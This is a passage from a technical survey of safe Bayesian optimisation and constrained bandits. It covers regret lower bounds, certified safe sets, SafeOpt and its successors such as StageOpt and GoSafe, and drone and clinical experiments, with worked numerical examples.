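GP draws allow lower regret than RKHS functions, even though they are rougher, because the RKHS bounds must hold for the worst function with norm at most $B$, whose maximum can lie in a low, narrow bump that takes many readings to find. A typical draw from a smooth GP has a single highest peak, clearly above the others, and falls away from it at least quadratically. The constants in Iwazaki's bound depend on how pronounced that peak is, so the theorem does not bound the expected regret over all draws, and it only describes growth with $T$ for a fixed dimension. In one dimension, $\sqrt{T}$ is also a lower bound. When Vakili and colleagues surveyed the field, they knew of no Bayesian lower bound for higher dimensions.

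### The step that a constraint breaks

Suppose now that the learner must also keep $g(x) \ge h$ and has a second GP for $g$. It chooses only from the certified safe set $S_t$, where the lower bound on $g$ is at least $h$, so every action it takes is safe if the intervals for $g$ hold. Most of the regret proof still applies, because the intervals for $f$ are as valid as before and the widths at the chosen actions still add up to at most $\sqrt{C_1 T\beta_T\gamma_T}$, whatever those actions are.

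The step that fails is the comparison $U_t(x^*) \le U_t(x_t)$. It holds only if $x^*$ was among the actions the learner could take. When $x^*$ is outside $S_t$, the learner has maximised the upper bound over a set that does not contain it, and its payoff may exceed every upper bound in the set. Let $x_t^{\circ}$ be the best action in $S_t$. The regret of the round then splits into two parts:

$$f(x^*) - f(x_t) = \bigl(f(x^*) - f(x_t^{\circ})\bigr) + \bigl(f(x_t^{\circ}) - f(x_t)\bigr).$$

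The original argument bounds the second part because $x_t^{\circ}$ is available. The first part is the regret from not yet having certified $x^*$, and more readings of $f$ do not reduce it. GP-UCB's rule ignores uncertainty about $g$, so once the payoffs in $S_t$ are clear, it does not favour a mediocre action whose tolerance reading would help to certify a better one.

In the numerical example, a permanent gap of 0.5 between $x^*$ and the best certified action would add 25,000 to the regret over 50,000 rounds, about twice the theorem's bound of 12,900 on the regret from learning $f$. The average regret could never fall below 0.5. For regret against $x^*$ to be sub-linear, the sum of these gaps must also be sub-linear, which it is if $x^*$ is missing from the certified set in only a vanishing fraction of the rounds.

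## When sub-linear regret is impossible

In some problems the learner can never certify the best safe action, so the gap in payoff is permanent. The smallest example has two actions. The learner knows that action $a$ is safe and pays 0.6, and that action $b$ pays 1.0, but $b$ is safe in one possible world and unsafe in another. The constraint value at $a$ is the same in both worlds, so readings at $a$ don't reveal whether $b$ is safe.

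Suppose a learner meets the every-round safety requirement in both worlds. In the world where $b$ is unsafe, the probability that it ever plays $b$ is then at most $\delta$. Until it first plays $b$, its observations have the same distribution in either world, so in the other world it also plays $b$ with probability at most $\delta$. There, each round at $a$ costs 0.4, and the expected regret over $T$ rounds is at least

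$$0.4\,(1-\delta)\,T.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the learner loses at least 0.38 per round on average, however long it runs, even though it already knows both payoffs. More readings at $a$ would not help.

The argument requires the learner to be safe in each world separately, as it must be when $g$ is fixed and unknown. Under the Bayesian assumption, $\delta$ also covers the random draw of $g$, so the learner may play $b$ if the unsafe world has a prior probability below $\delta$.

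### Safe sets that cannot grow

Sridharan and Yoo generalise this example. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the set of constraint functions that the learner's assumptions allow, and let $P$ be a set of safe actions that contains the seed set. Suppose that for every action outside $P$, some function in $\mathcal{G}$ agrees with $g$ everywhere on $P$ but makes that action unsafe. Then even exact values of $g$ on $P$ would not let the learner certify any action outside $P$ as safe. If the best action in $P$ also has a reward $c$ lower than that of the best safe action, every learner that is safe in every round has regret of at least $cT$. Their proof gives the learner all of $P$ as its seed set, which can only help the learner but still does not allow it to leave $P$.

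In the dose trial, the doses from 1 to 4 mg form such a set. Even if the learner knew that tolerance at 4 mg was exactly 64, the Lipschitz constant of 16 would guarantee only $64 - 16 = 48$ at 5 mg, which is below the threshold of 50. Here $c = 30$, the difference in efficacy between 4 mg and the best truly safe dose.

A linear constraint can also leave the learner stuck, even though linear functions are among the easiest to learn. Suppose that $g(x) = \theta^{\top}x$ with an unknown vector $\theta$, that the threshold is 0, and that $x = 0$ is the only seed. Every reading at $x = 0$ has mean zero, whatever $\theta$ is, so the learner learns nothing about $\theta$ and never finds out which way it may move.

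For functions described by a kernel, the outcome depends on smoothness. Suppose that $g$ has RKHS norm at most $B$ and that the learner knows it exactly on a set $P$. Let $\mu_P$ be the function of smallest norm that agrees with $g$ on $P$, and let $\sigma_P(x)$ be the GP's standard deviation after noise-free readings everywhere on $P$. The possible values of $g(x)$ are then exactly those in the interval

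$$\mu_P(x) \pm \sqrt{B^2 - \|\mu_P\|^2}\;\sigma_P(x).$$

If the lower end is below $h$ for every $x$ outside $P$, the set cannot grow. Under the squared exponential kernel in one dimension, exact values on any interval determine the whole function, so $\sigma_P$ is zero everywhere and the obstacle disappears in the limit. But extrapolating far beyond the interval would take an enormous number of noisy readings. Matérn kernels leave uncertainty even in the limit. With $\nu = 1/2$ and a length-scale of 2 mg, knowing the function exactly at every dose from 1 to 4 mg still leaves a standard deviation of 0.80 at 5 mg, compared with 1 under the prior.

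### Paying for information about the constraint

Many problems lie between these dead ends and the unconstrained case, because the learner can learn about $g$ by giving up some payoff. Sridharan and Yoo measure this trade-off in each round. Their algorithm keeps the set $\mathcal{G}_t$ of constraint functions that still fit the readings. An action belongs to the optimistic set if at least one of these functions makes it safe, and to the certified safe set $S_t$ if all of them do. An ordinary learning algorithm that does not account for safety produces a probability distribution $\tilde{p}_t$ over the optimistic set. A mapping then converts $\tilde{p}_t$ into a distribution $p_t$ over $S_t$, from which the learner draws its action.

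Let $\Delta_t(x)$ be the largest difference at $x$ between any two functions in $\mathcal{G}_t$. It measures how much the learner could still find out about the constraint by playing $x$. Written for payoffs instead of losses, the complexity measure is

$$V_\kappa(t) = \sup_{f}\Bigl\{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tilde{p}_t} f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_t} f(x)\Bigr\} - \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_t}\Delta_t(x).$$

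The first term is the payoff lost by playing the safe distribution instead of the proposed one, in the worst case over the payoff functions the environment may choose. The second term offsets this loss according to the information gained, and $\kappa > 0$ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

In the two-world example, the ordinary algorithm proposes $b$, and the only certified action is $a$. The loss is 0.4 and the two constraint functions agree at $a$, so $V_\kappa = 0.4$ for every $\kappa$. Suppose instead that $g(a)$ differs by 0.2 between the worlds, with $a$ still safe in both. While the learner is unsure which world it is in, $V_\kappa = 0.4 - 0.2\kappa$, which is zero at $\kappa = 2$. The loss from playing $a$ is still 0.4 per round, but after enough readings the learner knows which world it is in and can switch to $b$ if it is safe.

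The regret bound also depends on how complicated the class $\mathcal{G}$ is, which Sridharan and Yoo measure by its eluder dimension. Call an action $x$ $\epsilon$-dependent on earlier actions $x_1, \dots, x_n$ if any two functions in $\mathcal{G}$ that satisfy

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(g(x_i) - g'(x_i)\bigr)^2} \le \epsilon$$

also differ by at most $\epsilon$ at $x$. The eluder dimension $E(\mathcal{G}, \alpha)$ is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, for some $\epsilon > \alpha$, no action is $\epsilon$-dependent on the ones before it. It limits how often the learner can come across an action whose constraint value does not follow from what it has measured. For a finite class it is at most $|\mathcal{G}| - 1$, and for linear functions in $d$ dimensions it is of order $d\log(1/\alpha)$.

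Let $Q_T$ be a bound on the total squared error with which the learner predicts the constraint values of its own actions. Sridharan and Yoo prove that, with probability at least $1 - 3\delta$, every action is safe and, for every $\kappa > 0$,

$$R_T \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} V_\kappa(t) + \kappa \inf_{\alpha > 0}\Bigl\{\alpha T + \frac{20\,Q_T\,E(\mathcal{G},\alpha)}{\alpha}\Bigr\} + R_T^{\text{ord}} + \sqrt{2T\log(1/\delta)},$$

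where $R_T^{\text{ord}}$ bounds the regret of the ordinary algorithm. The expression in curly brackets bounds the information credits over the whole run. Rounds in which the remaining functions differ by less than $\alpha$ at the chosen action contribute at most $\alpha T$, and the eluder dimension limits the contribution of the others. If the product $Q_T E$ were a constant $C$, the best choice would be $\alpha = \sqrt{20C/T}$, and the expression would equal $2\sqrt{20CT}$. For finite classes $Q_T E$ does not grow with $T$, and for linear classes it grows like $(\log T)^2$, so this part of the regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, apart from a factor of $\log T$ in the linear case.

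A small eluder dimension is not enough to make learning possible. The class in the two-world example has two functions and an eluder dimension of 1, but $\sum_t V_\kappa(t)$ equals $0.4T$.

After each round, the learner in this theorem sees the payoff that every action would have earned, including unsafe actions. A bandit learner sees less and so cannot do better, which means the impossibility argument also applies to bandits. The upper bound does not carry over, and Sridharan and Yoo leave the bandit case to future work.

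Their lower bound shows that some term like $V_\kappa$ has to appear. It covers a simplified problem with fixed rewards, normal noise and a finite eluder dimension at every scale. Every unsafe action has the same reward as the best safe one, and the learner knows that reward in advance. If, for some $\kappa$, the long-run average of $V_\kappa$ stays positive whichever mapping the learner uses, no algorithm that is safe in every round has sub-linear regret. In the proof, the finite eluder dimension forces $\Delta_t$ at the chosen actions towards zero, so the information credit vanishes and only the lost reward remains. By then the certified set has stopped growing, and its best action is worse than the best safe action by a constant. Because the estimates become exact only in the limit, the theorem identifies problems with linear regret but gives no rate for a finite number of rounds.

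### Flat limits and steep payoffs

Noise creates a further obstacle, which Losalka and Scarlett describe with a single variable $s$ between 0 and 1, such as a dose. In the convention used here, tolerance falls as the dose rises, and the learner wants the highest safe dose. Suppose tolerance stays almost level at $h + \epsilon$ over a long range of doses before it drops below $h$. To find the boundary, the learner must distinguish $h + \epsilon$ from $h - \epsilon$, which takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ readings.

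If each reading has normal noise with a standard deviation of 5 tolerance points, a test with a 5% chance of error in either direction needs about $2.7 \times 25/\epsilon^2$ readings:

| Distance from the threshold $\epsilon$ | Readings needed |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 68 |
| 0.1 points | 6,800 |
| 0.01 points | 680,000 |

For a fixed $\epsilon$, the learner eventually certifies the level stretch as safe. But for any number of rounds $T$, there is a function with $\epsilon$ of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ that the learner cannot reliably distinguish from an unsafe one within $T$ rounds. If payoff rises with the dose, the learner loses a constant amount in every round, so no single sub-linear bound can cover all such functions. If the level stretch lies exactly on the threshold, the learner can never certify it.

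A payoff that jumps at the boundary has a similar effect, even when tolerance falls steeply there. A learner with noisy readings almost always stops slightly short of the highest safe dose. If efficacy rises from 60 to 70 only at that dose, the learner loses 10 points per patient.

Losalka and Scarlett exclude both cases by assuming that tolerance falls by at least $L_g'$ per unit of $s$ and that the payoff rises by at most $L_f$. If $g$ is uncertain by $w$ at the edge of the certified set, the boundary is then at most $w/L_g'$ away, and the learner loses at most $wL_f/L_g'$ by not reaching it. For example, if tolerance falls by at least 4 points per milligram, efficacy rises by at most 10, and $w$ is 2 points, then the boundary is within 0.5 mg and the loss is at most 5 points of efficacy. If tolerance may fall by as little as 0.4 points per milligram, the loss can be up to 50 points for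 the same $w$.

They argue from these examples, without a formal theorem, that assumptions of this kind are essential in their setting. The limit on $f$ is mild, because many common kernels guarantee it, including Matérn kernels with $\nu > 1$. An upper bound on the norm of $g$ cannot guarantee a minimum slope, because multiplying a function by a small constant flattens it and lowers its norm. Requiring $g$ to be strictly decreasing is not enough either, because $1 - s^2$ is strictly decreasing on the whole range but has zero slope at $s = 0$.

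A benchmark with a fixed safety margin also avoids the flat case, because the learner needs to know $g$ only to within the margin. This does not help in the two-world example, where $b$ can satisfy the constraint by any margin in the safe world.

### What safety costs when learning is possible

Safety can add to regret even where sub-linear regret is possible. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (Genalti, Stradi and colleagues, 2025) calculates the minimum regret that safety adds in multi-armed bandits (MABs), which have a finite list of actions with no assumed similarity between them. The paper's safety requirement is weaker than the one used so far. In each round the learner chooses a probability for every action, and only the average constraint value under these probabilities must reach the threshold. The learner knows one strategy that clears the threshold by a margin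 $\rho$.

This weaker requirement would let the learner avoid linear regret in the two-world example. Suppose that constraint values lie between 0 and 1, that the threshold is 0.5, and that $g(a) = 0.6$. The learner can then play $b$ with probability 1/6 and $a$ otherwise, because the average constraint value is at least $\tfrac{5}{6} \times 0.6 = 0.5$ even if $g(b) = 0$. It soon has enough readings at $b$ to find out which world it is in.

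For the lower bound, Genalti and colleagues construct four problems with three actions and a threshold of 1/2. With their costs converted to safety values, and payoffs measured relative to the best action in the first three problems, they are:

| Problem | Payoff of action 1 | Payoff of action 2 | Payoff of action 3 | Safety of actions 1 and 2 | Safety of action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | $-\Delta/2$ | $1/2 - \epsilon$ | $1/2 + \rho$ |
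| 2 | 0 | $-\psi/2$ | $-\Delta/2$ | $1/2$ | $1/2 + \rho$ |
| 3 | $-\psi/2$ | 0 | $-\Delta/2$ | $1/2$ | $1/2 + \rho$ |
| 4 | $-\psi/2$ | $-\psi/2$ | $-\Delta/2$ | $1/2$ | $1/2 + \rho$ |

Action 3 is the known safe strategy. In problem 1 the other actions fall just short of the threshold, so the learner must compensate by giving action 3 a probability of at least $\epsilon/(\epsilon + \rho)$ in every round. In problems 2 and 3 it could ignore action 3 altogether. Genalti and colleagues set $\epsilon = 1/(6\sqrt{T})$ and make $\psi$ of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ as well, so that $T$ rounds are too few to tell the problems apart reliably. A learner that is safe in problem 1 therefore also has to play action 3 fairly often in problems 2 and 3, where this only costs payoff. The expected number of rounds that problem 1 requires at action 3 is:

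| Margin $\rho$ | In 10,000 rounds | In 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 55 | 555 |
| 0.1 | 164 | 1,664 |
| 0.01 | 1,429 | 16,393 |

Each of these rounds costs $\Delta/2$. The learner also has to find out whether action 1 or action 2 pays more, which is the usual difficulty of a bandit problem, and problem 4 serves as the reference for that part of the proof. Together the two parts show that, for any algorithm, some problem has regret of at least order

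$$\frac{\Delta}{\rho}\sqrt{T} + \sqrt{\omega T},$$

where $\omega$ measures the average loss of the best strategy. The first term is the price of safety. It grows as the margin of the known strategy shrinks, and vanishes if that strategy is already as good as the best one ($\Delta = 0$).

The upper bound of Genalti and colleagues has the same dependence on $\Delta$, $\rho$ and $T$ in its first term, but its second term has an additional factor $1/\rho$, which they conjecture a better analysis would remove. *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (Bollini, Genalti and colleagues, 2026) describes regret of order $\sqrt{T}/\rho$ as tight under hard constraints, citing a 2025 result by Stradi and colleagues. The paper also notes that the factor $1/\rho$ can be removed if the learner may break the constraints to a limited extent.

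These results assume that the constraint readings come from fixed distributions. Genalti and colleagues cite a 2009 theorem by Mannor and colleagues that if an adversary chooses both the payoffs and the constraint values, no algorithm can keep both the regret and the total violation sub-linear.

### When actions lead to new states

In reinforcement learning, an action also affects which situation, or state, the learner faces next. A robot's movement may be harmless in itself but leave the robot where every further movement is dangerous. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) studies $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, in which every possible transition must be safe. Transition probabilities and safety values are linear in $d$ known features.

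The two-world problem reappears in this setting if the learner doesn't know which states an action can lead to. If it wrongly believes an action might lead to an unsafe state, it never tries that action, so its regret is linear if that action is the best. If it doesn't realise an action can lead to an unsafe state, it may take that action and end up there. Shi and colleagues therefore assume that the learner knows the set of possible next states for every action, though not their probabilities. They also rule out models in which every state can eventually be reached from every other, because no algorithm could then avoid the unsafe ones.

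Two further assumptions prevent the learner from getting stuck. The available actions must include the intermediate steps between the known safe action and every other action, so that the learner can move gradually towards a better one. Rewards and transitions must also change gradually. Otherwise, an action very close to the best one could earn much less, for example if the payoff jumps at the boundary, or could lead to much worse states later.

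Let $m$ be the smallest margin by which the known safe plan meets the threshold at any step, less an allowance for differences between possible next states. Shi and colleagues prove that the regret of any safe algorithm in the worst case is at least

$$\max\left\{\frac{dH\sqrt{K}}{16\sqrt{2}},\; \frac{H}{24\,m^2}\right\},$$

provided that $K$ is at least 32 times this amount. The three-action problems above suggest where a term like $1/m^2$ can come from. If actions 1 and 2 might fall short of the threshold by as much as action 3 clears it ($\epsilon = \rho$), the learner has to play action 3 half the time until it can rule this out, which takes about $1/\rho^2$ readings.

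The second term of the lower bound does not grow with the number of episodes. With $d = 2$, $H = 5$ and $m = 0.01$, it is about 2,080, and the first term exceeds it after about 22 million episodes. Beyond that point the lower bound no longer depends on the margin, but the regret bound for Shi and colleagues' algorithm still does, since it is of order $d^{3/2}H^3\sqrt{K}/m$. They conclude that some dependence on the margin is necessary. Their lower bound supports this for shorter runs, but it does not show that the factor $1/m$ must multiply $\sqrt{K}$.

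The constructions used to prove this extra regret do not cover functions described by a general kernel. The lower bounds for the unconstrained problem and the argument about safe sets that cannot grow still apply to such functions in the worst case. Neither determines how the regret of a safe GP learner must depend on its margin when learning is possible.

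## Expanding a known safe set: SafeOpt and its successors

How far a safe learner can expand its seed set in one step depends on the kernel, the confidence multiplier, and how far the tested action clears the threshold.

### How far one safe action reaches

Suppose the GP for the constraint function $g$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and the threshold is $h = 0$. After many readings at an action $a$, the learner knows that $g(a) = 1$ exactly. Let $\rho = k(a,x)$ be the correlation between $a$ and another action $x$. The posterior formulas then give a mean of $\rho$ at $x$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. With an interval of three standard deviations, the learner can certify $x$ only if

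$$\rho - 3\sqrt{1-\rho^2} \ge 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \rho \ge \sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949.$$

A correlation of 0.9 is not enough, because the lower bound at $x$ would be $0.9 - 1.31 = -0.41$. Under the squared exponential kernel, $\rho = \exp(-d^2/2\ell^2)$ at distance $d$, so the condition becomes $d \le \ell\sqrt{\ln(10/9)} \approx 0.32\,\ell$. In the dose trial with a length-scale of 2 mg, the limit is 0.65 mg, less than the distance to the next dose on the list.

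If $a$ clears the threshold by $v$ and the multiplier is $b$, the same calculation gives a reach of $\ell\sqrt{\ln(1 + v^2/b^2)}$. In length-scales:

| Multiplier $b$ | Margin 0.1 | Margin 1 | Margin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| 10.2 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The last row uses the multiplier from Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula in the earlier example, with $B = 3$. As the first column shows, expansion slows down near the edge of the safe region because an action that barely meets the threshold lets the algorithm certify almost no nearby actions as safe.

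Further readings help by revealing the slope of $g$. With $b = 3$, if the learner measures $g$ at the edge of the certified set and finds that it is exactly 1 there too, it can certify another 0.52 length-scales in the same direction.

The reachable safe set uses the Lipschitz version of this step. If $g(a)$ exceeds the threshold by $v$, every action within distance $v/L$ of $a$ is safe.

The two rules are closely related. For the squared exponential kernel, a bound $B$ on the RKHS norm implies $L = B/\ell$, so the Lipschitz rule reaches $v\ell/B$. With $v = 1$ and $B = 3$, this distance is 0.33 length-scales, almost the same as for the GP rule with $b = 3$. But the Lipschitz rule always allows for the steepest possible fall, even when several readings have shown that $g$ is level.

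### SafeOpt line by line

SafeOpt, introduced by Sui and colleagues in 2015, uses one function $f$ as both payoff and constraint, and its set of actions is finite. Each round has five steps.

1. For every action, the learner intersects the latest confidence interval with the previous one: $C_t(x) = C_{t-1}(x) \cap \bigl[\mu_{t-1}(x) \pm \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)\bigr]$. Let $\underline{c}_t(x)$ and $\overline{c}_t(x)$ be its lower and upper ends, and $w_t(x)$ its width. Seed actions start with the interval $[h, \infty)$.
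2. It certifies every action $x'$ for which some already certified $x$ satisfies $\underline{c}_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$. This gives the certified safe set $S_t$.
3. It lists the possible expanders $G_t$. These are the certified actions $x$ with $\overline{c}_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$ for some uncertified $x'$. If the true value at $x$ is near the top of its interval, more readings at $x$ could certify $x'$.
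4. It lists the possible maximisers $M_t$, which are the certified actions whose upper end is at least as high as the highest lower end in $S_t$.
5. It takes whichever action in $G_t \cup M_t$ has the widest interval, observes the noisy payoff and updates the GP.

The intersection in the first step keeps the intervals from widening again, so the certified set never shrinks.

For example, take four machine settings one unit apart, with $L = 16$ and $h = 50$. The intervals are $[86, 94]$ at setting 1, $[70, 84]$ at setting 2 and $[56, 74]$ at setting 3. These three settings are certified safe, but setting 4 is not, since its best lower bound is $56 - 16 = 40$. Settings 2 and 3 are possible expanders because their upper bounds would be high enough to certify setting 4 ($84 - 32 = 52$ and $74 - 16 = 58$). Of the three, only setting 1 can be the maximiser. The interval widths are 8, 14 and 18,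 so SafeOpt chooses setting 3, where the reward is at least 12 lower than at setting 1.

### What the theorem guarantees

Sui and colleagues assume that $f$ is $L$-Lipschitz with squared RKHS norm at most $B$, that the noise is bounded and has mean zero given the past, and that the learner has at least one seed, with every seed safe. They set $\beta_t = 2B + 300\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta)$. Write $\bar R_\epsilon(S_0)$ for the reachable safe set at accuracy $\epsilon$, and let $t^*$ be the smallest positive integer with

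$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}\gamma_{t^*}} \ge \frac{C_1\bigl(|\bar R_0(S_0)| + 1\bigr)}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad C_1 = \frac{8}{\log(1+\sigma^{-2})}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every action is safe, and from round $t^*$ onwards the certified action $\hat x_t$ with the highest lower bound satisfies

$$f(\hat x_t) \ge \max_{x \in \bar R_\epsilon(S_0)} f(x) - \epsilon.$$

The proof reuses a bound from the analysis of GP-UCB, which says that the squared interval widths at the chosen actions add up to at most $C_1\beta_t\gamma_t$. While $S_t$ stays the same, $G_t$ and $M_t$ can only shrink, so the widest interval in them cannot get wider. After about $C_1\beta_t\gamma_t/\epsilon^2$ rounds without expansion, every interval in $G_t \cup M_t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon$ wide.

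Suppose one more expansion step at accuracy $\epsilon$ could still add an action $x'$. Then some certified $x$ has $f(x) - \epsilon - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$. This $x$ is a possible expander, because its upper bound is at least $f(x)$. Its interval is at most $\epsilon$ wide, so its lower bound is at least $f(x) - \epsilon$, and the learner can certify $x'$. The certified set therefore keeps growing until it contains everything reachable at accuracy $\epsilon$. In the worst case it grows by one action at a time, so the bound contains the number of reachable actions. The best certified action always belongs to $M_t$, so $\hat x_t$ is within $\epsilon$ of it in value once the intervals there are narrow enough.

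The number of rounds the theorem requires, $t^*$, can be very large. With 100 reachable actions, $\sigma = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.01$, an RKHS norm of at most 3, an accuracy $\epsilon$ of 0.1 prior standard deviations and $\gamma_t$ fixed at 30, it is about 250 trillion. Chowdhury and Gopalan's narrower intervals reduce it to about 7.8 million, and halving $\epsilon$ would quadruple that figure. The experiments in the SafeOpt paper ran for 100 to 300 rounds, so they test the algorithm's behaviour long before the theorem guarantees a near-optimal answer.

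### The 2015 experiments

In these experiments, Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a heuristic they call Safe-UCB, which applies the GP-UCB rule inside the certified set and makes no special effort to expand it. They drew 100 random functions on a 50 × 50 grid and ran both algorithms from 100 different safe starting points on each. After 100 rounds, SafeOpt's best action was better on average than Safe-UCB's. Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck because it neglected low-reward actions just above the threshold, which it needed to test to reach better ones.

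The film experiment used the MovieLens-100k ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people. The safety threshold was the mean rating, and the algorithms could recommend only films the user had already rated. The spinal cord experiment used the muscle responses of injured rats to 351 stimulations, covering 126 electrode configurations. In both experiments, unconstrained GP-UCB violated the safety threshold early, while SafeOpt and Safe-UCB explored much of the reachable set and rarely made an unsafe choice.

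The average value of SafeOpt's actions was very close to Safe-UCB's in both applications, so expanding the safe set seems to have reduced the payoff very little. The film data are a weak test, however, because with ratings from 1 to 5 all the algorithms soon found a film with the top score.

### Separate constraints

A robot controller can perform well and still be unsafe, for example by following its target closely but with violent movements. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, therefore extended SafeOpt to several constraint functions separate from the payoff. Their algorithm, SafeOpt-MC, certifies an action as safe only if it passes the test for every constraint. In each round it chooses the possible expander or maximiser with the widest confidence interval for the payoff or any constraint.

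The theorem has the same form as SafeOpt's. With $q$ constraints, the learner gets $q+1$ readings per round, so the information gain after $n$ rounds is $\gamma_{(q+1)n}$ instead of $\gamma_n$. The choice of units also matters, because the learner compares widths across functions. If tolerance runs from 0 to 100 and efficacy from 0 to 1, the learner will mostly choose points that reduce its uncertainty about tolerance. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest rescaling the data or the uncertainties.

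They also dropped the Lipschitz constant in practice, because too low a value can lead to unsafe actions and too high a value makes the learner overcautious. This version certifies an action if its own lower confidence bounds meet the thresholds. They prove that it remains safe when the intervals hold, but they do not prove that it explores the whole reachable set. For the linear controller described below, they also fixed the multiplier at 2 and note that a constant multiplier roughly limits the failure probability in each round instead of over the whole run.

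Their experiments used a small quadrotor, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, which had to move one metre sideways within a five-second test. The first controller had two parameters, and a setting counted as safe if it did not perform much worse than the initial one. In 30 flights, the algorithm improved the controller without testing any setting whose performance fell below that threshold.

The same kind of constraint failed with a second, nonlinear controller. Position error alone favoured very aggressive settings, which amplified measurement noise, and the researchers stopped the experiment after a serious crash. They then added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on angular velocity, and the algorithm stopped expanding the safe set before it broke this limit. The original constraint did not describe what made a flight dangerous, so the crash could have happened even with correct confidence intervals.

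In another test, the drone flew in a circle of radius 1 m. The researchers treated speed as an additional input to the GP, so flights at 1 m/s also provided information about faster ones. They could then raise the speed to 1.8 m/s within the limits on tracking error and angular velocity.

### Choosing readings for what they reveal about safety

SafeOpt uses a wide interval as a sign that a reading will be informative. But a reading at an uncertain action may provide little information about the actions the learner wants to certify, especially if some readings are noisier than others. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) instead calculate how much a reading at a certified action $x$ would reduce uncertainty about whether another action $z$ is safe.

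With the threshold at 0, the GP gives $z$ a probability $p$ of being unsafe, which depends only on the ratio of its posterior mean $\mu$ to its standard deviation $\sigma$. The entropy of the yes-or-no question "is $z$ safe?" is

$$H(z) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p) \approx \ln 2 \cdot \exp\left(-\frac{1}{\pi \ln 2}\,\frac{\mu^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

With this approximation, the learner can average over all possible readings at $x$ using an exact formula. It then chooses the certified $x$ that gives the largest expected fall in entropy at any single $z$. The learner doesn't need a Lipschitz constant or a list of expanders, and $x$ and $z$ can range over a continuous domain.

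In the earlier GP example with $g(a) = 1$, a point $z$ one length-scale from $a$ has a 22% chance of being unsafe, so the entropy of whether $z$ is safe is 0.53 nats. A reading with noise of standard deviation 0.1, taken at the edge of the certified set nearest $z$, reduces the expected entropy to 0.29 nats. Another reading at $a$ would not reduce it, because the learner already knows $g(a)$.

To find good payoffs as well, Bottero and colleagues calculate how much each reading would reveal about the best payoff within the safe set. The learner takes the action with the largest information gain of either kind. They prove that the learner stays safe with high probability and learns the value of the reachable optimum to arbitrary precision. Their reachable set depends on what the GP can certify, rather than on $L$ as in SafeOpt. Like SafeOpt's theorem, their result does not bound cumulative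 regret.

### Jumping to a disconnected safe region

None of these algorithms can cross a gap that the learner cannot certify as safe. In a dynamical system, however, the learner can stop a trial partway through. GoSafe, introduced by Baumann and colleagues in 2021, starts an untested controller from a safe state and monitors the system as it runs. If the state gets too close to the limit from which a known backup controller can recover, GoSafe switches to the backup. The learner can therefore find a safe region that no chain of certified neighbours connects to the seeds.

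Losalka and Scarlett cite this work as an improvement for dynamical systems, while their own results concern static functions. The method needs measurements during each trial and a backup that can act in time. It could work for a drone, because the backup can take over if the drone starts to oscillate, but it would not work for oral drug dosing, because a doctor cannot withdraw a dose after the patient has swallowed it.

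### Why expansion is expensive in regret

In a SafeOpt round, the loss depends on why the learner chose the action. Suppose first that $x_t$ is a possible maximiser, and let $x_t^{\circ}$ be the best certified action. Their intervals overlap, or $x_t$'s lies higher, and neither is wider than $w_t(x_t)$, so

$$f(x_t^{\circ}) - f(x_t) \le 2\,w_t(x_t).$$

This is the same kind of bound as in the GP-UCB proof, and the sum of these losses is sub-linear whenever the sum of the widths is. No such bound holds if $x_t$ is only an expander, because the learner chose it for its uncertainty, regardless of its payoff. When payoff and constraint are the same function, expanders near the limit have almost the lowest payoff the constraint allows, as setting 3 did in the example.

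Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduce StageOpt, which separates expansion from optimisation. It first samples only expanders. Once every expander's interval is narrower than $\epsilon$, or after a fixed number of rounds, it runs GP-UCB inside the certified set. This suits problems where payoff and safety are measured in different units. For example, doctors can ask patients only about comfort during the first stage.

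One theorem bounds the length of the first stage, with a condition of the same form as SafeOpt's. A second bounds the number of further rounds until the best action found is within $\zeta$ of the best in the expanded set. Neither theorem bounds cumulative regret, but a bound follows for a finite list of actions. Let $T_0$ be the length of the first stage and $c$ the largest possible loss in a round. Against the best action in $\bar R_\epsilon(S_0)$,

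$$R_T \le c\,T_0 + R^{\text{UCB}}_{T - T_0},$$

where the last term is GP-UCB's regret in the second stage. For a fixed $\epsilon$, the bound on $T_0$ does not depend on $T$, so the average cost of expansion eventually vanishes.

This result is limited because the benchmark excludes any better action that the learner could certify as safe only with accuracy finer than $\epsilon$. The learner can shrink $\epsilon$ as the planned run gets longer, but the bound on the first stage grows at least like $1/\epsilon^2$. The bound also grows with the number of reachable actions, so it becomes useless if a continuous range of actions needs an ever finer grid. In the numerical example above, expansion alone could take millions of rounds.

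In the StageOpt paper's clinical experiment, expansion took up a large part of the run. Over ten weeks, the researchers ran 564 stimulation trials with a 32-electrode implant to improve one tetraplegic patient's grip. The physicians judged that the algorithm had reached the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, or 53% to 71% of the total. A smoothed curve of the results rose above the physicians' best choice after about 400 trials, and the algorithm tested no unsafe stimulation patterns.

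The experiment had one patient and no control group, so it cannot separate the algorithm's effect from recovery or practice. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes the patient's response does not improve over time.

They also compared StageOpt with SafeOpt on random functions over a 25 × 25 grid, for 100 rounds each. StageOpt expanded the safe set at least as fast and found good actions sooner. As in the SafeOpt experiments, the score was the best payoff found so far.

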